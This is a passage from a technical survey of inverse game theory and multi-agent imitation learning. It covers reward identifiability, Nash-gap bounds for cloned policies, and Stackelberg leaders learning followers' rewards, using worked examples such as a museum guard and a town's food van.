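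The third kind of change causes another problem when the observer treats the kicker's shot as a random outcome that follows the goalkeeper's dive. The three goalkeepers from the penalty example then differ only in how they spread the same average reward over the outcomes, so they are equivalent by Skalse and Abate's standards. This equivalence holds only while the kicker's policy stays fixed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this yes-or-no test with a limit on the error in the reward, and derive how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error exceeds that limit. With softmax, small departures matter most when an action is rare. A café that gains 3 from baking and has an η of 2 bakes on 99.75% of days. If distraction makes it choose at random on 2% of days, the share falls to 98.8%.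 An observer who doesn't know about the distractions will estimate a gain of 2.2 instead of 3, although behaviour has changed by only one percentage point.

### Separating payoffs from the rule of play

A researcher may not know what rule the players follow, even if nobody makes random errors. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) considers two firms that each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters pays its cost and receives c only if the other stays out. The firms know both costs, but the researcher doesn't. A firm with a negative cost always enters, and a firm with a cost above c always stays out. If both costs are between 0 and c, each firm wants to enter only if the other stays out.

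Suppose the firms play a Nash equilibrium in which the firm with the lower cost enters. Or suppose both are cautious and stay out whenever entering would require a guess about the other. Kashaev and Salcedo show that these two rules can produce identical data with different values of c. The table gives an example with costs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Its last row shows what happens if the government pays the first firm 0.5 for entering alone.

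| Share of markets | Cautious firms, c = 1 | Nash firms, c = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms enter | 25% | 25% |
| One firm enters | 61% | 61% |
| Neither firm enters | 14% | 14% |
| Neither firm enters, with the subsidy | 16% | 8% |

A government that assumes Nash play will expect the subsidy to nearly halve the number of unserved markets. If the firms are cautious, the number will rise instead, because the subsidy creates more markets in which each firm has to guess what the other will do.

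Kashaev and Salcedo give conditions under which the data can separate the two rules. Each firm needs an observed characteristic, such as its distance from the market, that affects only its own profit and influences behaviour only through that effect. In principle, this characteristic must take values across the whole number line. The unobserved costs must follow a normal distribution or another sufficiently rich family. Both firms must also avoid actions that no reasonable expectation about the other firm could justify, which excludes players who prefer to lose.

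If the second firm is so far away that it will certainly stay out, the first firm enters whenever its cost is below c, whichever rule the firms follow. The researcher can therefore infer c from how often the first firm enters such markets. In the example, it would enter 84% of them if c were 1 and 62% if c were 0.31. Once the researcher knows c, the markets where both firms might enter can be used to infer how the firms deal with the uncertainty. Kashaev and Salcedo extend the approach to some forms of collusion, but the data then don't determine all of the payoffs.

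Even under these conditions, researchers have to fix the variance of each firm's unobserved cost at 1, because multiplying all of a firm's revenues and costs by the same positive number changes none of its choices. The requirement on the observed characteristic is also demanding. If the data include no markets that one firm would certainly avoid, researchers have to rely on the assumed distribution of costs instead.

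## Policies copied from players in equilibrium

Someone who wants to play as well as the recorded players may not need to know their rewards. The simplest alternative is behaviour cloning, which takes each action in each state as often as the recorded players did. With enough data, this works well for a single decision-maker, because a copy that acts like the demonstrator in every state the demonstrator reaches earns the same reward. Researchers who study imitation of several players, called multi-agent imitation learning, usually assume that the demonstrators play an equilibrium and ask how close the copy comes to one.

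### A museum that nobody robs

Each night a burglar decides whether to stay at home or break into a museum. If he stays at home, he and the guard both get 0. If he breaks in, he goes to the gallery or the vault while the guard chooses which of the two to check. The game is zero-sum, and this table gives the burglar's rewards once he is inside.

| | Guard checks the gallery | Guard checks the vault |
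|---|---|---|
| Burglar goes to the gallery | −5 | 1 |
| Burglar goes to the vault | 7 | −5 |

If the guard checks the vault with probability q, the gallery is worth 6q − 5 to the burglar and the vault is worth 7 − 12q. At q = 2/3 both are worth −1, so the burglar stays at home. Any q between 7/12 and 5/6 deters him.

Suppose the demonstrating guard uses q = 2/3. A record of a thousand nights then contains only quiet nights, so it gives no information about q. A learner who copies the guard still needs a policy for the state missing from the record, and a common default is to make every action equally likely.

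| Guard's policy after a break-in | Guard's reward against the recorded burglar | Burglar's best possible reward | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, q = 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy, q = 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy, q = 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

All three guards behave identically in every recorded state and earn the same reward against the recorded burglar. But a burglar who learns that the copy has taken over can break in, go to the vault and gain an average of 1 a night against the guard with the even split, or 7 against one who always checks the gallery. Adding more quiet nights to the record wouldn't prevent this.

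### Matching value and limiting regret

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, gave the first thorough analysis of this problem in general Markov games. Their learner is a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each player and learns from an earlier mediator's recommendations. They distinguish two aims, a small value gap and a small regret gap. The value gap is the most that any player loses under the new mediator compared with the old one if everyone obeys. The regret gap is the most a player could gain by disobeying the new mediator, minus the most a player could gain by disobeying the old one. If the old mediator's recommendations were an equilibrium, nobody could gain by disobeying them, so the regret gap is the largest gain from disobeying the new ones.

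Write σ for the copy, σ_E for the demonstrator and φ for a player's deviation. The player's gain from deviating against the copy is the sum of three parts:

J(σ, φ) − J(σ) = [J(σ, φ) − J(σ_E, φ)] + [J(σ_E, φ) − J(σ_E)] + [J(σ_E) − J(σ)].

For the burglar who breaks in and goes to the vault, with the guard's copy at q = 1/2, this is 1 = 2 − 1 + 0. The first term on the right is the difference between the two guards after a break-in, which the record has no information about. The second is what the burglar would lose by breaking in against the demonstrator. The "0" is the value gap, which is zero because the copy is perfect on quiet nights. Tang and colleagues find that the value and regret gaps are equal when there is a single decision-maker, because there are no other players whose responses could differ.

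The regret gap can provably grow in proportion to the length of the game, even when the copy takes every action in every state exactly as often as the demonstrator. In one example, two players share a reward, and the demonstrator's recommendations lead them along a path with zero reward. One player can deviate into an unvisited state. The player would gain nothing by deviating if the demonstrator made the recommendations there, but under the copy's recommendations the player can reach states that give a reward of 1 per step. In a game of H steps, the copy's regret is H − 2.

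The deviation in this example benefits both players, since they share the reward. It still matters to a mediator who wants obedience, because it gives players a reason to disobey the copied policy. In a zero-sum game like the museum's, though, the player who follows the copied policy loses what the deviating player gains.

A small regret gap doesn't guarantee a small value gap either, because a mediator could move Ada and Ben from the stag equilibrium to the worse hare equilibrium.

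Tang and colleagues offer two ways to limit regret. The first requires the demonstrators to spend at least a share β of their time in every state. If the copying error is ε and one wrong step lowers a player's total reward by at most u, the regret gap of a cloned policy is of order εuH/β, and they give an example where it is that large. Their algorithm MALICE removes β from the formula by giving more weight to errors in states that a deviating player would visit often. However, ε then stands for the weighted error, which is hard to make small if the record has few visits to those states. The second, BLADES, lets the learner query the demonstrator for its action in any state that a deviation reaches, so the demonstrators need not have visited every state. Both algorithms loop over every possible deviation, and a player with three actions in each of ten states has about 200 trillion of them.

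### How much of the game the record must cover

Requiring visits to every state is stricter than necessary, because some states are of no use to an opponent. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, replace it with a condition on the states that a best response to the copy would reach. They take an opponent who best-responds to the copy, let it play against the original demonstrator, and compare how often it visits each state with how often the record does. The largest ratio for each player, added together, is the concentrability coefficient C. In two-player zero-sum games with N recorded plays, the Nash gap of the cloned policies is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

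C √(|S| |A| / N) / (1 − γ)²,

where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the larger player's number of actions. (This paper and its successor add the two players' regrets instead of taking the larger, which at most doubles the gap.)

Suppose the recorded burglar breaks in by mistake on one night in a hundred. A burglar exploiting the copy would break in every night, so the ratio for that state is 100. A thousand nights of records contain about ten break-ins, which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that the guard's observed frequencies fall outside the range that deters burglars. Recording a hundred break-ins takes about 10,000 nights and reduces that chance to about 4%.

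If the demonstrators have best responses to each other that lead into states the record never covers, C can be infinite. The paper proves that in that case, every algorithm that learns only from a fixed record has a Nash gap of at least 1/(1 − γ) in some game, even with unlimited data. Knowing how actions change the state doesn't help. In the example from Tang and colleagues, a learner with that knowledge could steer play back to familiar states. In this paper's game, each pair of actions in the critical unvisited state leads to a different new state, so the learner has no familiar state to return to.

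This left a gap between the two results, because the guarantee depends on best responses to the copy, while the impossibility result depends on best responses to the demonstrators. In the museum, the burglar's best response to the demonstrating guard is to stay at home, so the coefficient based on best responses to the demonstrators is finite, yet copying fails. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens in general, using a three-state game that works much like the museum. Breaking in is irrational against the demonstrator but profitable against the copy, so a record that covers only rational deviations isn't enough.

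The relevant quantity is therefore C_max, the largest coefficient over all policies a learner might end up with. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² samples. The proof uses two versions of the hidden state whose values differ by ε. Telling them apart takes about 1/ε² observations of that state, which makes up only about 1/C_max of the record. Behaviour cloning needs at most on the order of C_max²/ε² samples, ignoring other features of the game. No other method can improve on its 1/ε² dependence, although one might depend less heavily on C_max. If C_max is infinite, every method that learns from a fixed record has a Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60 on some game.

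Unfortunately, C_max is difficult to calculate even for a small grid, so a learner usually can't check the condition before relying on a copy.

Softmax demonstrators provide some coverage, because they make every possible mistake occasionally. But a policy copied from them reproduces those mistakes, so its Nash gap approaches theirs rather than 0 as the data grows.

### When a small copying error is enough

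Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study what a measured copying error implies about the Nash gap in games with any number of players. If the demonstrators visit every state and the copy matches how often they take each action in each state, the copy is identical to them and the gap is 0. Matching only how often they visit each state does not guarantee a small gap. In a three-state example, the demonstrators and the copy spend a third of their time in each state, but the copy takes different actions to move between them and earns −1 per step instead of an average of 2/3. At γ = 0.99 its Nash gap is at least 167. The same failure can occur when a policy is learned from records of positions without actions.

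They also show that, even when all the rewards are known, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given copying error is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient algorithm is known. However, this result concerns the best case, and a learner who needs a guarantee cares more about the worst case.

A worst-case guarantee is available if every demonstrator's policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response to anything the others might do. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the Nash gap among n players is then at most

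2nε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the average difference between the copied and demonstrated action probabilities, summed over actions, for the player with the largest error. With two players, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4, compared with a largest possible gap of 20. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 400 and the largest possible gap is 200, so the guarantee is empty unless the copy is much more accurate.

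Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr extend this to other games by adding to the numerator a term δ(ε), an upper limit on how far a player's best response can move when the others' policies change by ε. This doesn't help in the museum, where the copying error is 0 but the burglar's best response switches from staying at home to breaking in. They argue that entropy regularisation, which produces softmax responses, makes best responses change more gradually, but the learner still has to find a valid δ for each game. They also show that no useful δ holds across all games, even when only games where exact copying is safe are considered.

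### Asking the demonstrators what they would do

A learner that can question the demonstrators needs no coverage condition. In the museum example, it could play the burglar, break in repeatedly and watch the guard. The methods differ in how they find the states to ask about. The table shows how the number of questions grows as the target Nash gap ε shrinks.

| Method | How it finds informative states | Questions needed | Effect of halving ε |
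|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | Plays a best response to the current copy | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |
| MURMAIL | Looks for states where the copy and demonstrator differ most | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times as many |
| MAIL-WARM | Learns to reach every state before copying | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |

The first two, MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL, come from *Learning Equilibria from Data*. MAIL-BRO relies on an oracle that supplies best responses, but computing a best response requires the reward, which the learner doesn't know. MURMAIL avoids the oracle by training an opponent rewarded only for disagreement between the copy and the demonstrator.

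MAIL-WARM, from *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, keeps one player on the demonstrator's policy and trains the other to reach each state at each step of the game. It records play along these routes, repeats the process with the players' roles swapped, and clones the policies from the combined records. Its bound has the best possible dependence on ε, but also grows with the cube of the number of states.

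The same paper tested the methods on a three-by-three grid where two players race to a goal. Cloning's Nash gap stayed roughly constant regardless of the amount of data, but it was smaller when the demonstrators mixed several equilibria and so visited more states. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM reduced the gap with more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL. The game has only 72 states, and the demonstrators were computed equilibrium policies whose answers to queries were always correct.

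The main objection to using these methods outside a simulator is that the learner needs control of every player. MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL choose both players' policies during training. MAIL-WARM controls one player at a time, but the other must keep to its equilibrium policy however strangely the learner plays, and then the two must swap roles. For example, a museum could hire someone to play the burglar and test its guard, but it couldn't get a real burglar to demonstrate his policy on request while it controlled the guard.

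### Whether a recovered reward would help

A guard who knew the burglar's rewards could calculate q = 2/3 without seeing a break-in, but a record with no break-ins doesn't reveal those rewards. If both players are rational and the game is zero-sum, the record implies only that some policy of the guard makes breaking in unprofitable. A reward table with the gallery and vault swapped also satisfies this condition. A guard who relied on the swapped table would check the vault a third of the time, and the burglar could gain 3 by going there, compared with 1 if the guard split the checks evenly.

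Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, even when the learner can practise in the environment. Tang and colleagues analyse a joint version that repeatedly finds the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform the copy, then trains the copy on that reward. For a single agent, this prevents cloning errors from compounding over a long game. With several players, the worst-case bound on regret is the same as cloning's, εuH/β. If the rewards are unrestricted, the procedure only makes the copy match how often the demonstrators take each action in each state, so the copy's behaviour in unvisited states is as unconstrained as before.

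It helps if the reward has a structure that carries over from visited states to unvisited ones. Suppose the burglar's reward is θ₁ times the value of what he steals, minus θ₂ if the guard catches him, and that the gallery's contents are worth 1 and the vault's 7. If records from other museums, where he does break in, show that θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 5, the guard can work out the right policy here. A moderate error is harmless, since a guard who estimated θ₂ = 4 would check the vault 69% of the time, which still keeps the burglar at home. The guard could also replan if the museum moved its valuables. This all depends on the burglar having the same weights in every museum.

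Methods for gathering such evidence are less developed for games with many states than for one-step games. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault and colleagues list two open problems: how to explore the states of a dynamic game, and how to estimate rewards from its trajectories without assuming that players are short-sighted.

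## A leader who observes a follower under one fixed policy

A one-step game has no unvisited states, but a record of play can still lack information a player needs. Suppose a town plays music in its main square on some evenings, and a food van parks each evening either in the square or at the station. The van knows how often the town plays music, but has to choose where to park before it knows whether there will be music that evening. The town gets 1 when the van parks in the square and 0 otherwise. The town is the leader because it commits to a share of evenings with music, and the van is a softmax follower with η = 2.

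For years the town has played music on a random half of all evenings, and the van has parked in the square half the time. The town knows η and its own reward, but not the van's reward. It wants the van in the square more often, so it must decide whether to play more music or less.

### Two vans with the same record

Here are two possible tables of the van's rewards. In one the van does better by following the music, and in the other by avoiding it.

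| | Follows music: square | Follows music: station | Avoids music: square | Avoids music: station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| No music | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Let q be the share of evenings with music. A van that follows music gains 0.5 by choosing the square over the station when there is music and loses 0.5 when there isn't, so its average gain is

0.5q − 0.5(1 − q) = q − 0.5.

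For a van that avoids music, the average gain is 0.5 − q. At q = 0.5 both gains are zero, so either van would split its evenings equally between the two places. Comparing evenings with and without music doesn't help tell the two kinds of van apart, because the van chose its place without knowing whether there would be music.

The vans respond in opposite ways once the town changes its policy. In the table below, "loss" means the town's Stackelberg sub-optimality.

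| Evenings with music | Town's reward, van follows music | Loss | Town's reward, van avoids music | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0% | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0 |

The town can get at most 0.73 against either van. It gets 0.27 if it guesses wrong about the van, and 0.50 if it keeps mixing equally. The two losses in each row add up to 0.46, because the town's rewards against the two vans always add up to 1 and 0.73 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.46. The town can therefore reduce its loss against one van only by increasing its loss against the other, and no amount of further records at q = 0.5 would change that.

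### The impossibility result

Bergerault and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let r̂₂ be an algorithm's estimate of the follower's reward, and let μ̂ be a policy that would be best for the leader if the estimate were true. The observations strategically identify the reward if an algorithm with enough of them can, with high probability, make SubOpt(μ̂) as small as desired under the follower's true reward.

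Their Lemma 2 says that for every η > 0 there is a game in which this fails. Whatever single policy the leader was using during the observations, and however many there are, no algorithm can guarantee a sub-optimality of at most c_η with probability greater than 1/2. The proof gives

c_η = (ℓ(η) − 1/2) / 3, where ℓ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The proof uses the town's game but lets the town have played music on any share p of evenings, and the two candidate rewards depend on p. A van that follows music gains 1 − p from choosing the square when there is music and −p when there isn't, so if music plays on a share q of evenings, its average gain is q − p. A van that avoids music has the opposite gains, which average p − q. Both averages are zero at q = p, the share the town used, so the town's records are again the same for both vans.

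The town does best by always playing music for the van that follows it, which earns ℓ(η(1 − p)), and by never playing it for the other, which earns ℓ(ηp). For any q the town's two rewards still add up to 1, so its two losses add up to

ℓ(η(1 − p)) + ℓ(ηp) − 1.

Because ℓ flattens as its argument grows, this total is smallest when p is 0 or 1, where it equals ℓ(η) − 1/2. For η = 2, the minimum is 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38, compared with 0.46 at p = 0.5.

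The two losses total at least 0.38, so at least one of them must be 0.19 or more. Bergerault and colleagues set c_η to 0.127, a third of 0.38, so that no policy can meet the limit against both vans. At p = 0.5, for example, the town meets the limit against the van that follows music only if it plays music on at least 71% of evenings, and against the other van only if it plays music on at most 29%.

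An algorithm that chooses at random still receives the same distribution of records in both cases, so its probability of recommending at least 71% is the same in both, and so is its probability of recommending at most 29%. These two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. Tossing a fair coin to choose between always and never playing music succeeds with probability exactly 1/2 against either van, so the 1/2 in the lemma can't be lowered.

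The constant is less precise. Any fraction below a half would work in place of the third, and at p = 0.5 the town can't guarantee a loss below 0.23. The constant also depends on η, which measures how sharply the follower chooses. It is 0.008 at η = 0.1, because the town can hardly influence a van that chooses almost at random, and it approaches 1/6 as η grows.

### The scope of the result

The lemma uses a single game to show that ambiguity like that among the three goalkeepers can hurt the leader. It doesn't show that this happens in most games.

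The lemma fixes the leader's reward first, then the observed policy, and only then the two follower rewards, which the proof tailors to that policy. So every observed policy fails to separate some pair of vans, but a different policy could easily separate any particular pair. For example, if the town played music on 11 evenings in a row and noted where the van parked more often, it would identify the right van about 95% of the time.

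The lemma also concerns guarantees that hold for both vans. A town that was 80% sure its van followed music could always play music and expect to lose 0.09, compared with 0.23 if it kept mixing. An observer who knew that the recorded leader was using its best policy could copy that policy. That premise would be false for the town, since mixing equally is not the best policy against either van.

Finally, the proof gives the van a separate reward for every combination of actions. Suppose instead the town knew that whatever the van gained in the square on evenings with music, it lost there on evenings without. Only one number would then be unknown, and the town could eventually learn it by playing music on any share of evenings other than 50%. But if that share were 51%, the two vans would park in the square on 50.5% and 49.5% of evenings, and telling them apart with 95% reliability would take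 about 27,000 evenings, or 74 years.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether ambiguity matters to a single decision-maker. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce and g(R) the thing someone wants to compute from the reward. The data are sufficient if

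f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R)

for every pair of rewards. In the town's case, f(R) is the van's response to the observed policy and g(R) is the town's best policy. The two vans have the same f and different g, so the test fails. Skalse and colleagues also point out that if something is too ambiguous for a purpose, so is anything computed from it, which is why a cleverer algorithm can't rescue the town.

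A small change to the game makes it pass. Suppose the van's reward is now

θ₁ × (hundreds of people near the van) + θ₂ × (1 if there is music, 0 if not),

where θ₂ is how much the owner enjoys an evening with music, which she can hear from either place. The town knows the size of the crowds. With music there are 300 people in the square and 100 at the station, and without it there are 100 and 200. Choosing the square therefore gains the van 2θ₁ with music and −θ₁ without.

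If the town plays music on half of all evenings, the average gain is 0.5θ₁. If the van then parks in the square 73% of the time, its average gain is log(0.73/0.27)/2, or about 0.5, so θ₁ is about 1. The town can then predict that the van would choose the square 98% of the time with music every evening, so strategic recovery succeeds from one fixed policy. Exact recovery fails under every policy because the owner hears the music wherever she parks, so the van's choices never reveal θ₂.

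In *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023), Chen, Wang and Yang note that a leader who sees only quantal responses generally can't learn the absolute level of the follower's utilities.

### Directions a follower can distinguish

Bergerault and colleagues have a way to separate the harmless part of a linear reward from the rest. For a leader policy μ, let

ψ_μ(b) = Σ μ(a) φ(a, b), summed over the leader's actions a,

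be the average features of the follower's action b. As in the penalty game, a softmax follower's choices depend on the weights only through the differences ψ_μ(b) − ψ_μ(b′). The subspace of distinguishable directions, written G, contains every such difference for every leader policy, together with all their weighted sums. A change to the weights that is perpendicular to everything in G leaves the follower's response to every leader policy unchanged.

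With the crowds, the differences are (2, 0) when there is music and (−1, 0) when there isn't. G is the line of all multiples of (1, 0), so it has only one dimension, although the reward has two weights. The axis of the second weight is perpendicular to G.

A single fixed policy μ provides only its own differences, which span a subspace G_μ. If G_μ is all of G, any reward that fits the observed play also predicts the follower's response to every other policy, so the ambiguity is harmless whatever the leader's objective. In the crowd example, this holds for every share of music q except q = 1/3, where the van's average gain θ₁(3q − 1) is zero and its choices reveal nothing about θ₁.

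If G_μ is smaller than G, some direction v in G is perpendicular to G_μ. Followers with weights v and −v both choose evenly when the leader plays μ, but they respond differently to some other policy. A leader rewarded for the action that one of them favours under that other policy has no policy that is best against both. So whenever a fixed policy misses part of G, the leader may choose a suboptimal policy as a result, for some combination of leader and follower rewards.

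This is common when every combination of actions has its own weight. G then has |A|(|B| − 1) dimensions, where |A| and |B| are the numbers of leader and follower actions, and a single policy reveals at most |B| − 1 of them. That is half of G in the town's original game and a tenth when the leader has ten actions. With a few well-chosen features instead, G may be small enough for one policy to cover.

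Even when finite data cover G, some estimation error remains. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under a mild condition on the game, a leader who knows the follower's utilities approximately can still find an approximately optimal strategy.

### What the leader wants

Some leaders can do well without learning all of G. Let μ* be the leader's truly best policy and μ̂ the one it chooses using r̂₂. Bergerault and colleagues split the leader's loss into three parts:

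- the leader's true reward at μ* minus its predicted reward at μ*
- its predicted reward at μ* minus its predicted reward at μ̂
- its predicted reward at μ̂ minus its true reward at μ̂.

The middle part can't be positive, because μ̂ is the best policy according to the predictions. So if r̂₂ predicts the follower's response correctly at μ̂ and μ*, the leader loses nothing, even if the predictions are wrong everywhere else. The leader can check the prediction at μ̂ by adopting that policy, but it doesn't know which policy μ* is, so it can't check the prediction there.

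These two policies depend on the leader's own reward. If the town also valued music for its own sake, at 0.5 or more per evening, it should play music every evening whichever van it faced. Its record would be as uninformative as before, but the town would lose no reward by not knowing which van it faced.

Bergerault and colleagues also use a game in which only one of the leader's actions is informative. If the leader plays its first action, the follower gains ω by choosing its own second action. Otherwise, the follower is indifferent. The leader gets 0.75 for any action except its first. If it plays its first action, it gets 1 when the follower responds with its second and 0 otherwise. At η = 2, committing to the first action earns the leader 0.88 if ω = 1 but only 0.50 if ω = 0.

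If the leader never played its first action, the record contains no information about ω. A leader that keeps playing the safe actions gets 0.13 less than it could if ω = 1. If the safe actions gave the leader 0.9 and it knew that ω was at most 1, the first action could never be worth playing, so the leader wouldn't need to know ω.

### Choosing a policy without more data

A leader that can't change the record still has to choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true, without estimating the possible loss. In the original game, a town that did this could lose anything from 0 to 0.46, depending on which reward it picked. Averaging the two candidate tables doesn't help the town choose, because the average is 0.5 in every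 cell and all the town's policies tie under that reward.

Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest. They work with a single decision-maker, but the rule also applies to the town, which would continue to play music on half of all evenings. If the two vans are the only candidates, the worst loss is 0.23. If the van's rewards could be any numbers between 0 and 1 that fit the record, the policy is the same but the worst loss rises to 0.38, because the van could care twice as much about the music as either candidate does.

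They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it is too large, they advise collecting more feedback where possible and otherwise accepting a weaker guarantee.

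## A leader who questions a follower by changing its own policy

A town that plays music on exactly half of all evenings can't find out whether its food van follows music or avoids it. If the town plays music every evening for a few weeks, it can tell, because a van that follows music will park in the square 73% of the time and one that avoids music only 27%. The town has in effect asked the van a question by changing its policy. The number of such questions a leader needs depends on the follower's errors, and those errors can make the leader's task easier.

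### Followers who make no errors

Suppose the van is perfectly rational. It gains s by choosing the square over the station on evenings with music, and loses t by doing so on evenings without. It parks in the square whenever the town plays music on more than t/(s + t) of evenings, so its choice shows only which side of that threshold the town's policy is on. The town can start at 50%, move to 25% or 75% depending on the van's choice, and keep halving the range. After ten choices, it knows the threshold to within a tenth of a percentage point. It doesn't know how large s and t are, because doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged.

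Halving works because a leader with two actions has only one number to vary. Suppose instead that a guard divides her nights among ten shops, and a burglar robs any shop that she visits on fewer than 9% of nights. He stays at home only if every shop gets at least 9%, which leaves her 10% of her nights to allocate freely. The policies that deter him make up a billionth of all the policies she could choose. Each robbery shows her a shop she needs to visit more often, so this search is manageable, but in other games the follower's responses are less informative. According to *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, earlier methods by Letchford and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues need a number of responses that grows as a high power of the size of the game, and exponentially in the worst case.

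A perfectly rational follower also reveals nothing about how bad its unused actions are. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the follower gets 1 from its good action and 0.9 from its bad one, whatever the leader does. The leader's rewards are:

| | Follower takes the bad action | Follower takes the good action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first action | 100 | 0.9 |
| Leader's second action | −99 | 1.1 |

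Against a perfectly rational follower, the leader should choose its second action. But a softmax follower with η = 8 takes the bad action 31% of the time, so the leader's first action earns 31.6 on average and its second loses 29.9. The follower's errors greatly affect the leader's payoff, and they also show that the follower's own two actions are worth nearly the same to it.

### Combining the responses to several policies

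Wu and colleagues call this extra information the "blessing" of bounded rationality. They assume that the follower sees the leader's policy before acting and chooses by softmax, and that the leader knows η. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Return to the van with η = 2. If it parks in the square on 50% of evenings when the town plays music half the time, its average gain from the square is 0. If it parks there on 62% of evenings when the town plays music three-quarters of the time, its average gain is log(0.62/0.38)/2, or about 0.25. The town then has two equations:

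0.5 s − 0.5 t = 0

0.75 s − 0.25 t = 0.25

The solution is s = t = 0.5, so the van follows music. The town can now predict its response to any policy.

In general, a leader with m actions needs m linearly independent policies, because each policy reveals at most 1/m of the reward differences that matter. The number of policies needed doesn't depend on n, the number of follower actions, because each response from a follower with more actions gives more equations.

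Sampling error in the average gains is magnified more in the recovered rewards when the leader's policies are closer together. An error of 0.01 in each average gain can become an error of 0.05 in t if the town compares music on 50% and 75% of evenings, and an error of about 1 if it compares 50% and 51%. Wu and colleagues avoid this with their PURE method, in which the leader plays each of its actions on its own for a while. The town would play music every evening, then stop entirely, and estimate s and t directly from the two sets of responses. The method also suits followers who can't easily judge a leader's probabilities, and leaders such as regulators who can't change policy often.

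The number of responses needed is of order

m log(mn/δ) / (ρ ε²),

where ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action under the policies tried. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error in the reward table is then at most of order ε/η, apart from shifts that don't affect choice. The ρ appears because the equations use logarithms, so the leader must know each probability to within a small percentage of its size. In N responses, an action with probability ρ appears about ρN times, which gives a relative error of about 1/√(ρN).

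Wu and colleagues treat η as a constant and take ρ to be of order 1/n for typical followers, so the requirement grows only moderately with the size of the game. They cite experiments in which people's η was about 7.6 when rewards ran from 0 to 1. At that value, a player choosing between two actions whose rewards differ by 1 takes the worse one about once in 2,000 choices. The requirement can still grow exponentially with η, though not with the number of actions.

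The recovered reward is also useful against a perfectly rational follower, provided the leader allows for error. If the bakery sells coffee on just under half of all days, a small mistake in its estimate of the café's threshold could lead the café to bake, cutting the bakery's average reward from about 3.5 to 1.5. Wu and colleagues suggest mixing the planned policy with one that makes the desired response clearly better for the follower. If the errors in the café's estimated rewards add up to at most 0.05, the bakery should sell coffee on about 42% of days. This keeps the café from baking and lowers the bakery's average reward by about 0.08.

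The tests of PURE used random games with ten actions per player. Collecting a million responses to the ten pure policies gave smaller errors than spreading the same number over 100 or more random policies. The followers were simulated because the records of human play that the researchers wanted were proprietary.

The method also depends on knowing the form of the errors. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies perfectly rational followers whose rewards change at random each round. If the leader knows neither the possible rewards nor their probabilities, and sees only the follower's actions, no algorithm can guarantee that the leader's average loss relative to the best fixed policy will shrink to zero. A softmax follower is a special case, since it chooses as a rational player would if its rewards received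 new random disturbances each round. Wu and colleagues can solve their problem because the leader knows how those disturbances are distributed.

### How much error is most informative

For a follower with two actions, we can calculate exactly how informative each choice is. Let g be the gap in average reward and p the probability of the better action, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−ηg)). If the follower takes the better action, the log of that choice's probability changes with g at the rate η(1 − p). If it takes the worse action, the rate is −ηp. The Fisher information is the average square of this rate:

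p × η²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × η²p² = η² p(1 − p).

The standard error given earlier for an estimated gap is one over the square root of the product of N and this information. The table shows the results when the gap is 1.

| η | Probability of the better action | Information per choice | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 510 |
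| 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 240 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

The information peaks at 0.44 when η is about 2.4. It is lower for near-random play because η² is small, and for near-perfect play because p(1 − p) is small. The last figure in the table is optimistic because 22,000 choices at η = 10 include only one error on average, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

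A leader can do little about a nearly random follower except collect more data, although it also has less to gain from influencing one. With a nearly perfect follower, the leader can learn more by changing the gap. Suppose the café has η = 10 and gains 1 from baking when the bakery sells coffee but loses 1 when it doesn't. If the bakery sells coffee on half of all days, the café's average gain from baking is 0, so it bakes half the time and the information per day is 10²/4, or 25. That is more than 5,000 times as much as when the bakery sells coffee every day. A nearly perfect follower is therefore very informative near its threshold, which the bakery can find by repeatedly halving the range where it could lie.

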